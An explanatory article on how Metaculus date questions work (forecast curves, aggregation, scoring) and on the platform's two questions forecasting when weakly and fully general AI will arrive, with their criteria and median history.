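# Metaculus date questions and the forecasts of when general AI will arrive

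## What a date question asks and how a forecaster answers it

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where members of the public give probabilities for future events. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it in 2015, and a public benefit corporation runs it. Its questions cover science, technology, health, geopolitics and AI. Some are date questions, which ask on what date something will happen. Each forecaster answers with a probability distribution over a range of dates. The best-known date questions ask when the first general AI system will arrive, and writers on AI timelines often quote the median dates from these forecasts.

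The platform resembles a prediction market, but nobody trades on it. In a market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus asks forecasters for the probability itself, as its *FAQ* explains, and combines their answers into a Community Prediction that gives recent forecasts more weight. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in 2023 that large financial rewards tempt traders to manipulate outcomes, while forecasters on her platform mostly cooperate. She had an interest in the comparison, and the platform does pay cash prizes. Metaculus (2025) reported more than 17,000 registrations for one $25,000 contest. Metaculus differs even more from an opinion poll. Pollsters ask what people feel or want, usually with no right answer, whereas a Metaculus question is meant to end in a fact that the platform can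 use to score every forecaster.

### One curve in place of many deadlines

An alternative to a date question is a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the event will happen before 2027, before 2028 and before 2029. Metaculus also supports this format, which it calls a "question group". Each question resolves separately, forecasters may skip some of them, and the answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

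Forecasts for a series of deadlines sometimes contradict each other. In Manifold's *By when will SpaceX re-fly a Super Heavy booster*, a set of deadlines on a prediction market site, traders at one point gave 84% to a reflight before 1 October 2025 and 74% to a reflight before 1 January 2026. Any reflight before October is also a reflight before January, so at least one of those probabilities was wrong. A Manifold user who wanted a proper date format listed, as one requirement, that the probability must never fall as the deadline moves later.

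A date question has that rule built in. The forecaster submits a single distribution, and the cumulative probability at any date in the range is the answer to the yes/no question with that deadline. According to Metaculus' documentation for programmers, the platform stores the forecast as 201 cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points along the date axis, and each must exceed the one before it by at least 0.005 percentage points. A forecaster therefore cannot submit a forecast in which arrival by January 2026 is less likely than arrival by October 2025.

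The list of deadlines still has one advantage, which is that its author can add more as the event draws near, while a date question keeps the same 200 steps throughout. If the steps are evenly spaced, each covers about 27 days in a fifteen-year range and nearly eleven months in a 180-year range.

### The range, the bounds and the sliders

Whoever writes a date question has to choose a range of dates for it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises making the range wide enough that the true date is very unlikely to fall outside it, but no wider. Each end of the range is either closed, which means forecasters can't put any probability beyond it, or open, which means they must put at least 0.1% there. An end should be open if there is even a small chance that the true date lies beyond it.

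Metaculus introduced open bounds after date questions. When its *Me-calculus* (2016) announced numerical and date forecasts, forecasters spread a fixed amount of probability over a defined range, more widely if they were less confident. That works badly for an event that may never happen, because if both ends of the range are closed, someone who doubts that supersonic passenger flight will return must still put all of the probability on dates when it does. The redesign in Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* opened the ends. On the supersonic question, every outcome after 2030 would now earn the same points and could count as "never". The announcement is undated but must predate February 2020. It describes forecasts with several peaks as a future feature, and Metaculus' *New feature*, which introduced them, lists a cumulative graph as still to come. That graph arrived on 24 February 2020,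 according to Anthony in *Platform update thread*.

The same redesign replaced the Gaussian, the familiar bell curve of statistics, with the logistic curve. The two look much alike near the middle. For a logistic curve with centre m and width s, the cumulative probability at date x is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)),

and a quarter of the probability lies earlier than m − s·ln 3, a quarter later than m + s·ln 3. The difference is in the tails. Take a Gaussian and a logistic curve whose quartiles both sit three years either side of the centre. The Gaussian leaves about 0.35% for dates more than twelve years after the centre, and the logistic leaves about 1.2%. Since forecasters earn points according to how much probability they placed near the true date, the fatter tail makes a large miss less costly. Metaculus gave a second reason as well: when the centre lies beyond the range, the part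 of a logistic curve left inside it is close to a simple exponential, rising towards the bound.

To enter a forecast, the user drags sliders under a graph. A square slider moves the peak of the curve, and round ones on either side change its shape. At first, the probability beyond an open bound was whatever part of the curve extended past it, and users could not set it directly. A forecaster can now build the forecast as a weighted sum of several logistic curves, called components, and choose the weight of each. The forecaster can set the probability of "later or never" to almost any value by moving one component entirely past the upper bound and adjusting its weight.

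A forecast can probably have up to five components, the limit given in both the FAQ and the original announcement. The limit in Metaculus' short guide for beginners is adding "up to four", which is consistent with five if the first curve isn't counted.

A small change in weights can move a median date a long way. A forecaster who thinks an event will come around either 2030 or 2050 might enter two narrow curves. The median is close to 2030 if the earlier curve has 55% of the weight, but close to 2050 if it has 45%, so a shift of ten percentage points moves the median by about twenty years. In either case, readers who see only the median can't tell that the forecaster had two scenarios in mind.

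Forecasters can also state a distribution without dragging curves. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard methods: asking for the probability of each of several set ranges, or asking for quantiles, the values below which stated shares of the probability lie. Metaculus has adopted quantiles alongside its sliders. A proposed change to the platform's open-source code, *issue/3857/feat/copying-distributions* (lsabor, 2026), provides for both kinds of input.

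Under the graph, a table lists the forecaster's median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the probability beyond each open bound, next to the same figures for the Community Prediction. The probability beyond an open bound is easy to overlook, but it sometimes matters most. In Metaculus' *When will be the first successful launch of a Starship second stage* (2021), which concerned the reuse of a stage that had already flown, the community put 72.9% beyond the end of the range, so the table could give only a lower limit for the median, ">14 May 2022".

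### Reading a forecast

The graph can show cumulative probability or, by default, probability density, which takes more care to read. Time is continuous, so any exact instant has a probability of zero, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out. The height of the density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around a date, and the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them.

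In an invented forecast, the range runs from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2041, with an open upper bound. The forecast is level within each period to make the arithmetic easy to check, though a real one would be smooth. A flat forecast over the whole range would have height 1 throughout.

| Period, from 1 January to 1 January | Probability | Cumulative probability at the end | Density, even axis | Average density, stretched axis |
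|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2027 | 5% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2027 to 2029 | 30% | 35% | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| 2029 to 2033 | 40% | 75% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2033 to 2041 | 10% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.4 |
| After 2041, or never | 15% | – | – | – |

The chance of the event before 2030 is 45%, which is the 35% accumulated by the start of 2029 plus 10% for that year. Another half year brings the total to 50%, so the median date is the middle of 2030. The cumulative probability reaches 25% at the start of May 2028 and 75% at the start of 2033, so the middle half of the forecast lies between those dates. The remaining 15% is the chance of "later or never". Someone certain that the event will come in 2045 and someone certain that it never will would both put all their probability beyond the bound, so the platform would record the same forecast for both.

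The last column of the table needs explaining. Authors can choose a logarithmic axis, which gives more room to near dates and squeezes distant ones together. Metaculus' question on the first weakly general AI system has such an axis: it runs from 2020 to 2200, and its labels go 2024, 2027, 2030, 2036 and on in ever longer jumps. In the formula that the programmers' documentation gives, a date that lies a fraction t of the way through the range in calendar time appears at position

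u = ln(1 + t(r − 1)) / ln r,

where r sets how strong the stretching is. With r = 16, the four periods in the table, which last one, two, four and eight years, each take up exactly a quarter of the axis.

The forecast is the same, but its peak has moved. On the even axis, the curve is highest in 2027 and 2028. On the stretched axis, it is highest from 2029 to 2033, because that period's 40% now occupies the same width as the 30% before it. Both curves are correct, because density is probability per unit of axis and the units have changed. The median stays in the middle of 2030 on both axes, and the quartiles and the chance of the event before 2030 also stay the same, because stretching an axis doesn't change the order of the dates. This is a good reason to quote the median of a date question and to distrust any claim about the "most likely year" based on the curve's peak.

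The stretching also means that when a forecaster draws a bell curve that looks symmetrical on the screen, it is lopsided in calendar time. If the curve's centre is at 2029 on this axis and its lower quartile is at 2027, its upper quartile is at 2033, twice as far from the centre in years.

### How a date question resolves

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they use its written resolution criteria, not the background text on the question page. The question resolves to the date on which the criteria were met, even if conclusive evidence and the ruling come much later. Dates on the graph are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and "before 2030" means before midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 2030. If the criteria specify a period but not which moment in it counts, the default is the midpoint, such as noon for a day or the 15th for January.

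The FAQ's example of an ordinary resolution is Metaculus' *When will the next Public Health Emergency of International Concern be declared* (2021), about the World Health Organization's highest level of alert. The organization declared one on 23 July 2022, and the question resolved to that date. The middle half of the community's forecast ran from 21 July 2022 to 4 July 2023, with a median of 4 October 2022, so the declaration came two days after the start of that interval. The community put 0.8% of the probability after December 2031, the end of the question's range.

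A question can also resolve beyond its range. ThirdEyeOpen (2021) asked *When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?*, referring to the first stage of SpaceX's Starship rocket. The question was open to forecasts from April to July 2021, and the community median was 26 September 2021. No booster had flown by the upper bound, 29 March 2022, so the question resolved as later than that date, as it would have if no booster ever flew. The booster first flew on 20 April 2023 (Davis, 2023, *SpaceX's Starship test flight succeeds despite not reaching orbit*), almost thirteen months after the range ended.

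Forecasters can badly underrate the chance that an event will happen much later than they expect. In Metaculus' *When will a SpaceX Starship reach orbit?* (2021), 149 people gave a median forecast of 7 May 2022, and the middle half of the forecast spanned less than five months. They gave only a 0.3% chance to any date after 1 January 2025, which is how the question resolved. One rocket programme is thin evidence about forecasters in general, but it shows that a narrow middle half can be far from the actual date when the whole schedule slips.

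Some questions end without a date. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't settle what they mean for the answer, or when events overturn an assumption behind the question. Nobody receives a score in either case. Metaculus introduced this distinction in April 2023; before that, it called both cases ambiguous. The FAQ gives the date question "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" as an example of one that deserved annulment, because its author had not defined "ignition". The word's meaning depends on the fusion method, the researchers who use it and what they count as energy going in and coming out.

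## How the forecasts are combined and scored

Forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like, but only each person's latest forecast counts towards the Community Prediction. Metaculus numbers these latest forecasts from 1, the oldest, to N, the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The Community Prediction excludes bots by default. When a question opens, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction, usually for two or three days, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

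These weights are steep. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,100 times as much as the oldest. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes substantially, and the arithmetic bears this out:

| Forecasters | Newest forecasts that together hold half the weight | Weight held by the newest √N forecasts | Weight held by the older half of the forecasts |
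|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 43% | 3.7% |
| 400 | 26 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 54 | 40% | under 0.001% |

On a question with 1,600 forecasters, the 54 who forecast most recently have as much influence as the other 1,546. The number of forecasters shown on a question page therefore greatly overstates how many people substantially influence the current figure. People who update often also have more influence than people who answer once, because each update makes their forecast the most recent again.

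A forecast's weight depends on its place in the order of forecasts, not on its age, as a Metaculus employee points out in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. The newest forecast on a question has the largest weight even if it is three years old. If fifty people forecast on a question after a piece of news, last week's forecasts can lose most of their weight.

*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* (2023), also by an employee of the platform, measured how much one person can affect the Community Prediction by recomputing it on yes/no questions with each forecaster removed in turn. More than 90% of contributions changed its accuracy score by no more than 2%, but one person could sometimes change it by 5 to 10%, even with over 100 forecasters. Some of the large effects came from people who had entered the current Community Prediction as their own forecast. According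 to the author, such copies make the combined forecast slower to move later. Date questions may behave differently, because Metaculus probably combines forecasts on them in another way.

A forecaster's track record does not affect how much weight their forecast gets in the combined forecast. Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that gave more weight to people with better records, but retired it in November 2024.

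### Averaging curves and averaging dates

For a yes/no question, the Community Prediction is a weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities. For a date question, forecasters submit probability curves, which can be combined in several ways.

Metaculus most likely combines date forecasts by taking a weighted average of their cumulative probabilities at each date, though its documentation is not entirely clear. Its FAQ refers to "a median or a weighted aggregate" of the forecasts, apparently depending on the type of question, and its documentation for programmers shows that Metaculus stores the combined date forecast as a cumulative curve, as it does each individual forecast. But the *Scores FAQ* calls the Community Prediction a median without making an exception for dates.

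The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over 2027 to 2031 and another spreads his evenly over 2030 to 2070, and that both have the same weight. If x is a date between 2030 and 2031, the average of their cumulative probabilities is

½ · [(x − 2027)/4 + (x − 2030)/40],

which reaches 50% at x ≈ 2030.9, or late November 2030. Their own medians are 2029 and 2050, and the average of those is 2039.5. So the same two opinions give a combined median in 2030 or in 2039, depending on whether one averages the curves or the dates.

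Averaging the curves preserves the forecasters' disagreement, and the middle half of the combined forecast runs from 2029 to 2050. Averaging the dates at each level of cumulative probability instead gives a narrower middle half, 2034 to 2045, and the first, more confident forecaster considers every date in it impossible. That is a reason to prefer averaging the curves, but the resulting median moves later much more easily than earlier, because it falls almost exactly where the first forecaster's range ends. Shifting ten percentage points of weight to the second forecaster moves the median from late 2030 to 2036.7, while shifting ten points to the first moves it only to 2030.3.

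A third method would take the median of the cumulative probabilities at each date, which would make the combined median the median of the forecasters' own medians. With a third person who agrees with the second, and equal weights, this gives 2050, compared with 2040 for the average of the curves and 2043 for the average of the three medians. This is the only one of the three methods for which half of the forecasters expect the event before the community median and half after, which is how readers often interpret it. If Metaculus averages the curves, as seems likely, the community median is the date at which the forecasters' average probability reaches 50%, and a minority who are very sure of an early date can make it much earlier than the date most forecasters would give.

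Some users would prefer that Metaculus summarise forecasts by their mean. One complaint in *Metaculus and medians*, a discussion among forecasters, is that a median obscures the upper tail and the people who predicted it. The thread also gives the weak AGI question as a case where an expected value "would be silly". Probability beyond an open bound has no date attached, so the mean depends on the date chosen for it. If 15% of a forecast lies on "later or never", counting that share as 2150 instead of 2050 moves the mean by fifteen years but doesn't change the median, as long as less than half of the probability lies beyond the bound.

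### Forecasts that nobody updates

A forecast stands until it is changed or withdrawn, so a question open for decades can collect many forecasts from people who no longer think about it. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. It emails a reminder beforehand, and users can change the percentage in their settings. A withdrawn forecast stops earning scores and drops out of the Community Prediction, but the past record doesn't change.

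The combined forecast can change when a forecaster withdraws, even if nobody changes their mind. In Metaculus' own example, three people put a yes/no question at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

Ten per cent of the time a question is open is short for most questions but very long for a few. It is about five weeks for a question open for a year, six years for one open from 2020 to 2080, and eighteen years for one open from 2020 to 2199. Metaculus doesn't specify whether the rule also covers forecasts that people made before the feature existed. This probably matters little on a popular question, because the recency weights have already reduced those forecasts to almost nothing. On a question with few forecasters, an old forecast can keep a substantial share of the weight for years.

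When a forecast of a date goes stale, some of its probability can end up on dates that have already passed. The invented forecast from the earlier table of densities has 35% of its probability before 2029 and 40% from 2029 to 2033. If 2029 arrives and the event has not happened, that 35% lies in the past. A forecaster who still believed in the rest of the curve would remove that part and scale up what remains, which would move the median to April 2032. If the forecaster does nothing, the median stays at the middle of 2030, nearly two years earlier than the forecaster's own beliefs imply. Metaculus' FAQ describes no automatic correction for this. On a question open for sixty years, a forecast entered at the start of 2026 could stand until almost the end of 2031, when nearly two-thirds of the probability in this example would lie in the past.

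Probability assigned to dates that have already passed always makes a combined forecast's median too early, and only new forecasts can reduce this effect.

### The score at a single moment

Metaculus scores a date forecast by its density at the date to which the question resolves. The basic quantity is the log score, the natural logarithm of that density. Users see it in two forms, of which the Baseline score is the simpler:

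Baseline score = 100 × (ln density − ln baseline) / 2.

The baseline is the density of a flat forecast. It is 1 if both ends of the range are closed, 0.95 if one is open and 0.9 if both are, because Metaculus's flat forecast puts 5% of its probability beyond each open bound. This formula comes from the 2024 text of the *Scores FAQ*. It probably still holds, because the current text still lists the best and worst possible scores as +183 and −230, which fit the formula.

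On a question with one open bound, a forecast scores about +83 if its density at the true date is 5, and about −78 if it is 0.2. Metaculus adds 0.01 to the density everywhere, because otherwise a forecast with zero density at the true date would score minus infinity. This makes the minimum score about −230.

The score depends only on the probability density a forecast gave to the actual outcome, not on the forecast's median, so a narrow forecast that misses by two years can score the same −230 as one that misses by fifty. When Metaculus redesigned its scores, it considered rules that give credit for coming close. It surveyed its users, found them fairly evenly split, and kept the existing approach, which is a little simpler.

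The Baseline score also depends on the axis the question's author chose. If the event happened in 2027 or 2028, the invented forecast would score +43 on the even axis, but only about +12 on the stretched one, using the average density for those years. The same forecast scores lower because it is compared with a forecast that is flat along the axis, which puts more probability on near dates when the axis is stretched.

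When the event falls outside the range, there is no density to score, so Metaculus treats the question as a yes/no question about whether the date lies beyond the bound and scores the total probability the forecaster put there. It's less clear which forecast scores zero. On the ordinary yes/no scale, where a forecast of 50% scores zero, someone who had put 15% on "later or never" would get −174. If Metaculus instead compares the 15% with the flat forecast's 5%, using the same formula as for dates inside the range, the score is +55. The second reading fits better with the published minimum of −230, since on the ordinary scale the smallest permitted probability, 0.1%, would score −897.

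The other form, the Peer score, is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. A forecaster who gave the true date a density of 5 when everyone else gave it 2.5 gets +69. Participants' scores add up to zero. The choice of axis doesn't affect them, because stretching the axis multiplies everyone's density at the true date by the same factor.

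The log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus illustrates this with a yes/no question. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and enters 80% can expect a Baseline score of +28. Entering 90% would score higher if the event happened, but the expected score is only +21.

### The score over a question's life

Metaculus calculates a forecaster's final score by averaging over the time between a question's opening and its scheduled close. It scores the forecast standing at each moment and counts any period without a forecast as zero. The averaging is meant to reward people for updating, because Metaculus wants the Community Prediction to be accurate throughout, not only at the end. The company acknowledges that a person with good judgement and little time can score badly by failing to keep up.

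Date questions often resolve long before they were due to close. When they do, Metaculus also counts the remaining time as zero, a rule it calls score truncation. Suppose a question opens in August 2020, is due to close in January 2080, and resolves in November 2030. Only about 17% of its scheduled time earns a score. A forecaster who held a density of 5 at the true date throughout would get +83 for those ten years and zero for the other forty-nine, and finish with +14. One who held a density of 0.2 throughout would finish with −13.

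Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's full planned duration, even if the question resolves early. This rule, called truncation, can seem to penalize people for being right about an early date, and the *Scores FAQ* has an entry for those who wonder why they got so few points. It keeps forecasters from gaining by exaggerating the chance of an early date. Suppose a question is due to run for sixty years. If Metaculus averaged only over the time until resolution, this year's forecast would make up the entire score if the event happened this year, but only a sixtieth of it if the event came in sixty years. Forecasters could then improve their expected scores by overstating the chance that the event will happen soon and giving more honest forecasts later. Truncation removes this incentive because this year's forecast counts for a sixtieth of the score in either case.

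Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing their job immediately. If Alex passes, there is still a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. An honest forecaster would enter a 24% chance of job loss this week and 5% for the remaining 51 weeks. A forecaster could instead enter 99% this week and then switch to 5%.

| Strategy | Expected score without truncation | Expected score with truncation |
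|---|---|---|
| Honest: 24%, then 5% | +36 | +56 |
| Exaggerated: 99%, then 5% | +68 | +48 |

Truncation therefore keeps the score proper, which means that forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. But a proper score doesn't guarantee much reward for effort, and on a very long question the reward is tiny. Suppose that careful research lets a forecaster double the density at the true date, from 2.5 to 5, a month sooner than they otherwise would have. During that month, the forecast scores about 35 points higher. Averaged over a question that lasts a year, this adds 2.9 points to the final score. On the question that runs from 2020 to 2080, the same amount of research adds only 0.05.

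Routine updates to a long-range forecast also add little to the final score. If a forecaster in 2029 removed the 35% of probability that the hypothetical forecast placed on dates that had already passed, the density on every later date would rise by a little over half. That is worth about 22 points at any given moment, but keeping the gain for a year adds less than 0.4 points to the final score on the sixty-year question. Anyone who wants points would do better to spend the time on questions that close next month. Many people update AI forecasts anyway, presumably because they find the subject interesting or important, in which case the scoring does very little to keep the forecasts current.

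To keep its score proper, Metaculus can't wait until a question resolves and then decide to count only the years before that. But by its own account, properness requires only that the weight of each day be fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to be equal across sixty years. Metaculus could give the first ten years most of the weight, or schedule an earlier close, and forecasters would still do best by reporting what they believe. It could also score forecasts at one chosen moment, as its "spot scores" already do, by default when it first reveals the Community Prediction. A spot score would reward a good first judgement about a distant event without diluting it over decades, though it would give forecasters no reason to update afterwards.

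## The two questions on when general AI will arrive

Metaculus has two main date questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Metaculus' co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote the older one, the weak AGI question (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*), which opened on 18 January 2020. Matthew Barnett wrote the general AGI question (*When will the first general AI system be devised*), which opened on 23 August 2020. The titles differ only by the word "weakly", which may have been added later, because an early version of Aguirre's text used much the same tests to define "an artificial general intelligence".

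In October 2026, Metaculus still listed both questions as open, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The median dates were 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Both were the same as in July, which is unlikely for questions this active, so the figures probably date from the middle of the year.

### What counts as weakly general

Aguirre's question asks for a single system that can do four things, each of them easy for a typical college-educated person. The wording from March 2023 survives in a copy labelled Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The system must be able to:

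1. reliably pass the kind of Turing test that earns a Loebner Silver Prize;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable data set where humans reach 90%;
3. match the 75th percentile of that year's human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of a standard SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
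4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

Metaculus has since dropped the limit of ten SAT exams.

The system must also be "unified". Aguirre's examples are that it could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. He intends this requirement to exclude separate programs for each task that have been joined together for the test, not to add a separate test of introspection.

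On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on X that only the Atari game remained of the question's criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he returned to the list in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. The question requires a single model to meet all the criteria, but newer models can presumably do whatever their predecessors could, so his use of three models matters less than whether each result satisfies the written criterion.

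GPT-4's SAT result meets the requirement. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model scored 700 out of 800 on the math section, around the 89th percentile. The old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data would have been an obstacle, because a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than that, and outsiders can't inspect what a company trained on.

Mollick's second item is doubtful as stated. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the reader has to work out what "it" is. GPT-3 scored about 89% on the original set but 78% on WinoGrande, the harder version that Aguirre names. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande. Later models very probably exceed 90%, but developers have largely stopped reporting the test, so a published score that settles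 the matter is hard to find.

The Turing test claim is the weakest of the three. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, and nobody ever won its silver award, which was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rated this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. The claim for GPT-4.5 presumably rests on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Jones and Bergen listed in the *‘GPT-4.5’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website. Their judges, students and online workers, chatted for five minutes with a person and a model side by side. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A practised judge with more time could use easy tricks, such as asking for something the model's maker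 forbids. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass a casual test, but a contest with expert judges is harder, and Aguirre's criterion also requires passing "reliably".

### The Atari game

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground maze, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no signal about whether it is doing well. Specialised programs had found all 24 rooms by 2018, but they couldn't also take an SAT exam, and they used billions of frames of play. The question allows a hundred hours, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second.

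*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, by whybyfire, describes an early attempt with a general system, OpenAI's first web-browsing agent. The author judged the real game far beyond Operator's vision and motor control, and built a simplified platform game instead. Operator worked out how to use a badly explained grappling tool, then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving upwards. It finished after the author explained the problem. The author concluded that Operator satisfied the original intention of the criterion, which is generous, since the criterion is about a particular game that Operator couldn't play.

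Models have become much better at unfamiliar games since then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, dated 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of game environments that it had to learn as it played. The model could carry forward notes it chose. A current model could therefore plausibly explore the 24 rooms. *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires precisely timed jumps, but slowness needn't disqualify a model, because the limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of play, which seems to allow a tester to pause the game while the model thinks.

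Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much stricter limit of 30 minutes. During 2025, the community's median forecast was that AI would meet it in the first months of 2026.

### The harder version

Barnett's question replaces all four tests, and asks only that "at least some humans" can complete them. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, preserves an older version of the wording. The system must be able to:

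1. reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions, favour the humans and unmask the machine;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 of about 2021, or an equivalent, when equipped with suitable actuators and given instructions written for people;
3. average at least 90% across all tasks in a question-answering data set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every task;
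4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer to each.

A single demonstration is enough for the first two tests, and Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. The same "unified" requirement applies, with model assembly in place of the video game.

By March 2026, the third criterion had become easier to meet. The text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* still requires a 90% average but no longer sets a minimum for each task. The change was sensible. Researchers who rechecked the data set, MMLU, in 2024 found errors in more than half of the questions they examined on virology, one of its 57 subjects, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still have scored below 75% in that subject. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged above 90% in 2024, which satisfies the current wording.

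Current models could probably meet the programming criterion, since they handle tasks far harder than interview problems. But APPS dates from 2021, and developers no longer usually publish results for it or for WinoGrande.

Passing a five-minute text test with a casual judge is little evidence that an AI could pass the question's two-hour test, which uses text, pictures and sound and has a hostile judge. In October 2025, the community median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. No robot seems to have built the Ferrari by late 2026. The Ferrari criterion could keep the question open long after AI systems can do every kind of office work, because a company could automate that work without giving its AI control of a robot.

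At the time of that 2029 forecast, the median for the general AGI question was June 2033, four years later. Forecasters may have expected the robot to come last. But a gap like this would appear even if they considered all four criteria equally hard, because the question resolves only when the last one is met, and that usually happens later than when any particular one is met.

### Who decides, and how a question stays open

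Aguirre's question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it can satisfy the criteria. If people disagree about a system, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. Barnett's question is the harder of the two, but it is easier to resolve in one respect. It has the same two routes and adds a third, in which a committee of Barnett and two experts can settle the question by vote, apparently even if nobody has demonstrated or claimed anything.

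Either question can therefore stay open after a qualifying system exists. Nobody has much reason to test one model on an old SAT paper, a retired language benchmark, a chatbot contest and the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and then publish the results together. Developers could instead state that their system would pass, but they would gain little from saying so about the game.

Developers tend to make much grander claims, which don't help resolve the question. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left it to users to decide whether this model met the definition. A far more modest claim, that the model could satisfy Aguirre's four criteria, might have settled the question.

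Some forecasters allow for this. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and one trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified" requirement. Suppose a forecaster thinks that systems already qualify but that nobody will prove it before 2028. If they expect the proof to come from a new system, they should enter 2028 or later.

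Forecasters who expect a ruling that an existing system qualifies have reason to enter a past date. Both questions resolve to the first date on which the successful system and its capabilities were publicly described, however much later the ruling comes. If a panel decided in 2028 that GPT-6 Astra had qualified from the start, the weak question could resolve to September 2026. So probability on past dates can reflect a current forecast here, whereas on most questions it would be left over from stale ones.

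The lower quartile on the weak question was 23 September 2026, so if the forecast had not changed by December, more than a quarter of its probability would lie in the past. Someone certain that no existing system will ever qualify would discard that part and scale up the rest, which would move the latest median from September 2027 to around the autumn of 2028. Someone who expects a retrospective ruling would leave the median unchanged.

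### How the medians have moved

The earliest figures for the weak question are rough. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that in early 2020, when there were only about 20 forecasters, the median was 2050. According to a 2022 forum discussion, *6 year decrease of metaculus agi prediction*, the median fell to 2032 by August 2020 and rose to 2047 by October 2021. The discussion seems to be about the weak question, since one participant describes that question's four tasks as almost solved.

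From late 2024 on, the table's figures come mostly from stored copies of Metaculus' own pages. A dash means there is no figure for that date.

| Date of figure | Weak: median | Weak: middle half | General: median | General: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | – | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – | mid-2057 | – |
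| 2023 | January 2026 | – | October 2031 | – |
| About December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | – | – | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | – | – |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
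| February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | – | September 2032 | – |
| About mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median date moved almost 17 years earlier on the weak question and about 25 years earlier on the general one. The Decoder attributed this to progress in language models. By then, the number of forecasters on the weak question had risen to 747.

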